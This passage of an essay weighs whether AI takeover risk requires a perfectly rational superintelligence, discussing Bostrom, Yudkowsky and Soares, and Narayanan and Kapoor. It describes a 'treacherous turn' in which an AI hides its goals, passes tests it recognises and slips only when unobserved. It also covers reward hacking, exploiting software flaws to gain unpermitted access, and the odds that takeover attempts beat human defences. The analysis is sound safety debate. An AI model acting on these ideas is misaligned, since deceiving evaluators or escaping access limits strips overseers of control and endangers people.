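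The objection is stronger against acausal trade, in which two agents cooperate without contact because each predicts that the other will do its part. Neither can rely on such a deal if the other's choice depends on chaos. AI Impacts adds that deals that don't require a detailed model of the other agent could still work.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a subtler example, in which an AI's only goal is to have made at least a million paperclips. It makes them, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has miscounted. Checking again could raise its expected utility by up to 0.000001, and nothing else has any value to it, so a perfect maximizer would spend whatever resources it could get on further checks. Bostrom concludes that even a modest-looking goal could lead an AI to expand without limit.

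A bounded agent might stop checking. Its other estimates probably contain errors much larger than one in a million, so it may be unable to tell whether another check is worthwhile. Its designers could also make it ignore gains that small. Bostrom objects that an agent that accepts any good enough plan might still pick an extreme one. That is possible, but it would depend on which plans the agent considers first rather than follow from its goal.

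The argument is much stronger if the AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Every additional million paperclips is then a real gain, so even a careless agent would have a reason to keep expanding.

### Arguments that need only a large advantage

Bostrom's main argument does not require perfection. He argues that an AI far more capable than people could gain enough advantage to dominate the world, that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and that its goals would not by default be good for people. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable agents removed the assumption of optimality from one formal version of the claim about resources. When Bostrom sketches a takeover, he assumes only that the AI's plan is not so stupid that people today could foresee its failure.

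Other writers require even less of the feared system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem*, which argues that AI could cause human extinction, starts from the AI companies' aim of building systems that can do anything a human can. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* points out that an AI could reshape the future without surpassing people at every intellectual activity.

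Deception is the part of Bostrom's argument where small imperfections matter most. He warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and acts on its real goals once it is strong. If such an AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving itself away in each test, and the tests were independent, its chance of passing 5,000 tests would be about 0.7 percent. But an AI that could reliably recognize tests might pass them all and slip only when it was unobserved. Even if people saw a slip, they would have to understand what it meant and act on it.

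In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also define superintelligence by comparison with people, as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, where steering means bringing about chosen outcomes. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that two excellent predictors will probably agree, while two minds that are excellent at steering may aim for quite different outcomes. The worry about an AI's goals therefore requires only that greater ability doesn't automatically produce the right goals.

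Another page of the supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, suggests that strong superiority in just one or two respects, such as speed, may be enough for a decisive advantage. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times per second. Even if it took 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neuron firing, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person and do a year's thinking in 53 minutes.

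How much extra speed would help a superintelligence depends on the task. It adds little where the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem and there is no shortcut. The machine would also have to wait for the results of experiments it could not simulate, which Genewein and colleagues list among the limits on any superintelligence. They add that such general limits rarely settle whether an AI could do a specific thing, such as cure ageing.

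The supplement also cites the Spanish conquistadors as people who turned relatively small advantages into dominance. But they had thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of their opponents. The example shows that a modest advantage can be decisive in favourable circumstances, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

An AI could also gain a large advantage from the amount of thinking it can do. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay imagines an AI that can do the work of 10 trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at 100 times human speed. That is more than 100,000 times as much thinking as everyone alive today could do. It would not be omniscient, and pinball would still be hard to predict, but people could hardly keep up with it.

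In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to assuming that a superintelligence is certain to succeed. They argue that we can easily predict that the chess engine Stockfish will beat us, even though we can't predict its moves without playing at least as well as it does. They infer that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will achieve whatever goal it pursues.

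The inference requires superior rather than perfect skill, but it also requires an outcome that such skill can achieve. The chess engine Leela did not always beat strong club players when it started without a rook. The outcome of a conflict with AI would similarly depend on each side's starting resources, the size of the AI's advantage, and whether people found the AI's weaknesses in time. The book's title implies great confidence about all of these, and the theory of ideal agents neither justifies nor refutes that confidence.

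### Narayanan and Kapoor on power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that debates about AI should focus on power instead of intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate.

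Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable indefinitely. They want to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, whereas many who fear superintelligence doubt this is possible and focus on giving the systems the right goals.

They also argue that unpredictability in the world often matters more than limits on thought. In many areas, they say, some error is unavoidable and people are already close to that minimum. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI can far outperform people where speed matters, as in chess, but they think few real tasks are like that.

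The forecasting and persuasion results so far don't confirm these predictions, but they don't refute them either. The best human forecasters still led in 2025, and the 2026 persuasion study measured donations, which Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out people often make voluntarily.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI will be much easier to control. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve everything automatically or lose business to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods that engineers already use, such as audits, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and "least privilege", giving each program only the access it needs. They also expect badly designed systems to fail early. For example, if a robot was asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them, its owners would shut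 it down long before they let it run a factory.

We can conclude little about danger from the impossibility theorems, partly because danger also depends on power. An agent with mediocre judgement could do great harm if it controlled a power grid, and even one with perfect judgement could do almost nothing without access to money, machines or people.

The main weakness of Narayanan and Kapoor's position is that it relies on people to decide how much access an AI has. Software usually enforces those decisions, and software has flaws. Genewein and colleagues mention work in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that could let a program gain permissions nobody gave it. The AI also drafted repairs, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI helps defenders. But a hostile AI with the same skill could exploit such a flaw before anyone repaired it.

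Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and which they kept observing until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. This is a good reason to do the research, but it does not justify treating the risk as small in the meantime.

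### Imperfect servants, designers and attackers

The results that rule out a flawless adversary also rule out some safeguards people might want against it. Rice's theorem makes a perfect safety checker impossible. Engineers can still prove particular facts about a program designed to be verified, for instance that it never opens two valves at once. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such methods but consider it unrealistic to seek a guarantee that a superintelligence will share human values. Nobody has a formal statement of those values to check a program against. Even a superintelligence that shared them could misjudge how to promote them, because it would face the same hard problems of prediction and planning as other agents.

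No designer can foresee everything an AI will do, and this difficulty begins before the AI is as capable as its designer. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* compares AI systems with their operators. In 1966 a chess program could do nothing that a human master could not. By 1986 programs were still clearly weaker than masters but could sometimes surprise them.

Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares keeping a superintelligence under control to landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions beforehand. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because a jolt from its unfolding legs triggered the touchdown signal and its engines shut down too early. Other landers have succeeded without perfect foresight because they had sensors and spare fuel to correct for surprises. The argument that people will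 get only one chance therefore depends on whether a failure would be irreversible and whether engineers can leave enough room for error, not on the AI being perfect.

An AI that designed a more capable successor would have the same problem. It might be unable to prove that the successor would keep the original AI's goals, so it might hesitate to build one, or build one and lose control of it.

Whether imperfection helps people or the AI depends partly on which of them must succeed every time. If an AI's plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90 percent chance of success, and any failure exposes the plan, it succeeds only 35 percent of the time. But if people face 100 independent attempts and have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, they stop them all only 37 percent of the time.

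Imperfect agents may also do harm that an ideal one would avoid. An imperfect agent might overrate its chances, start a conflict that its evidence suggested it would lose, and do great damage before losing. A well-meaning AI could mix up two drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a boat-racing program that kept circling to hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They expect agents trained to maximize a single long-term objective to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. KataGo's blunders suggest that usually superb agents may be more worrying. People would probably trust them with more important work than obviously incompetent ones, so their rare mistakes could do more damage.
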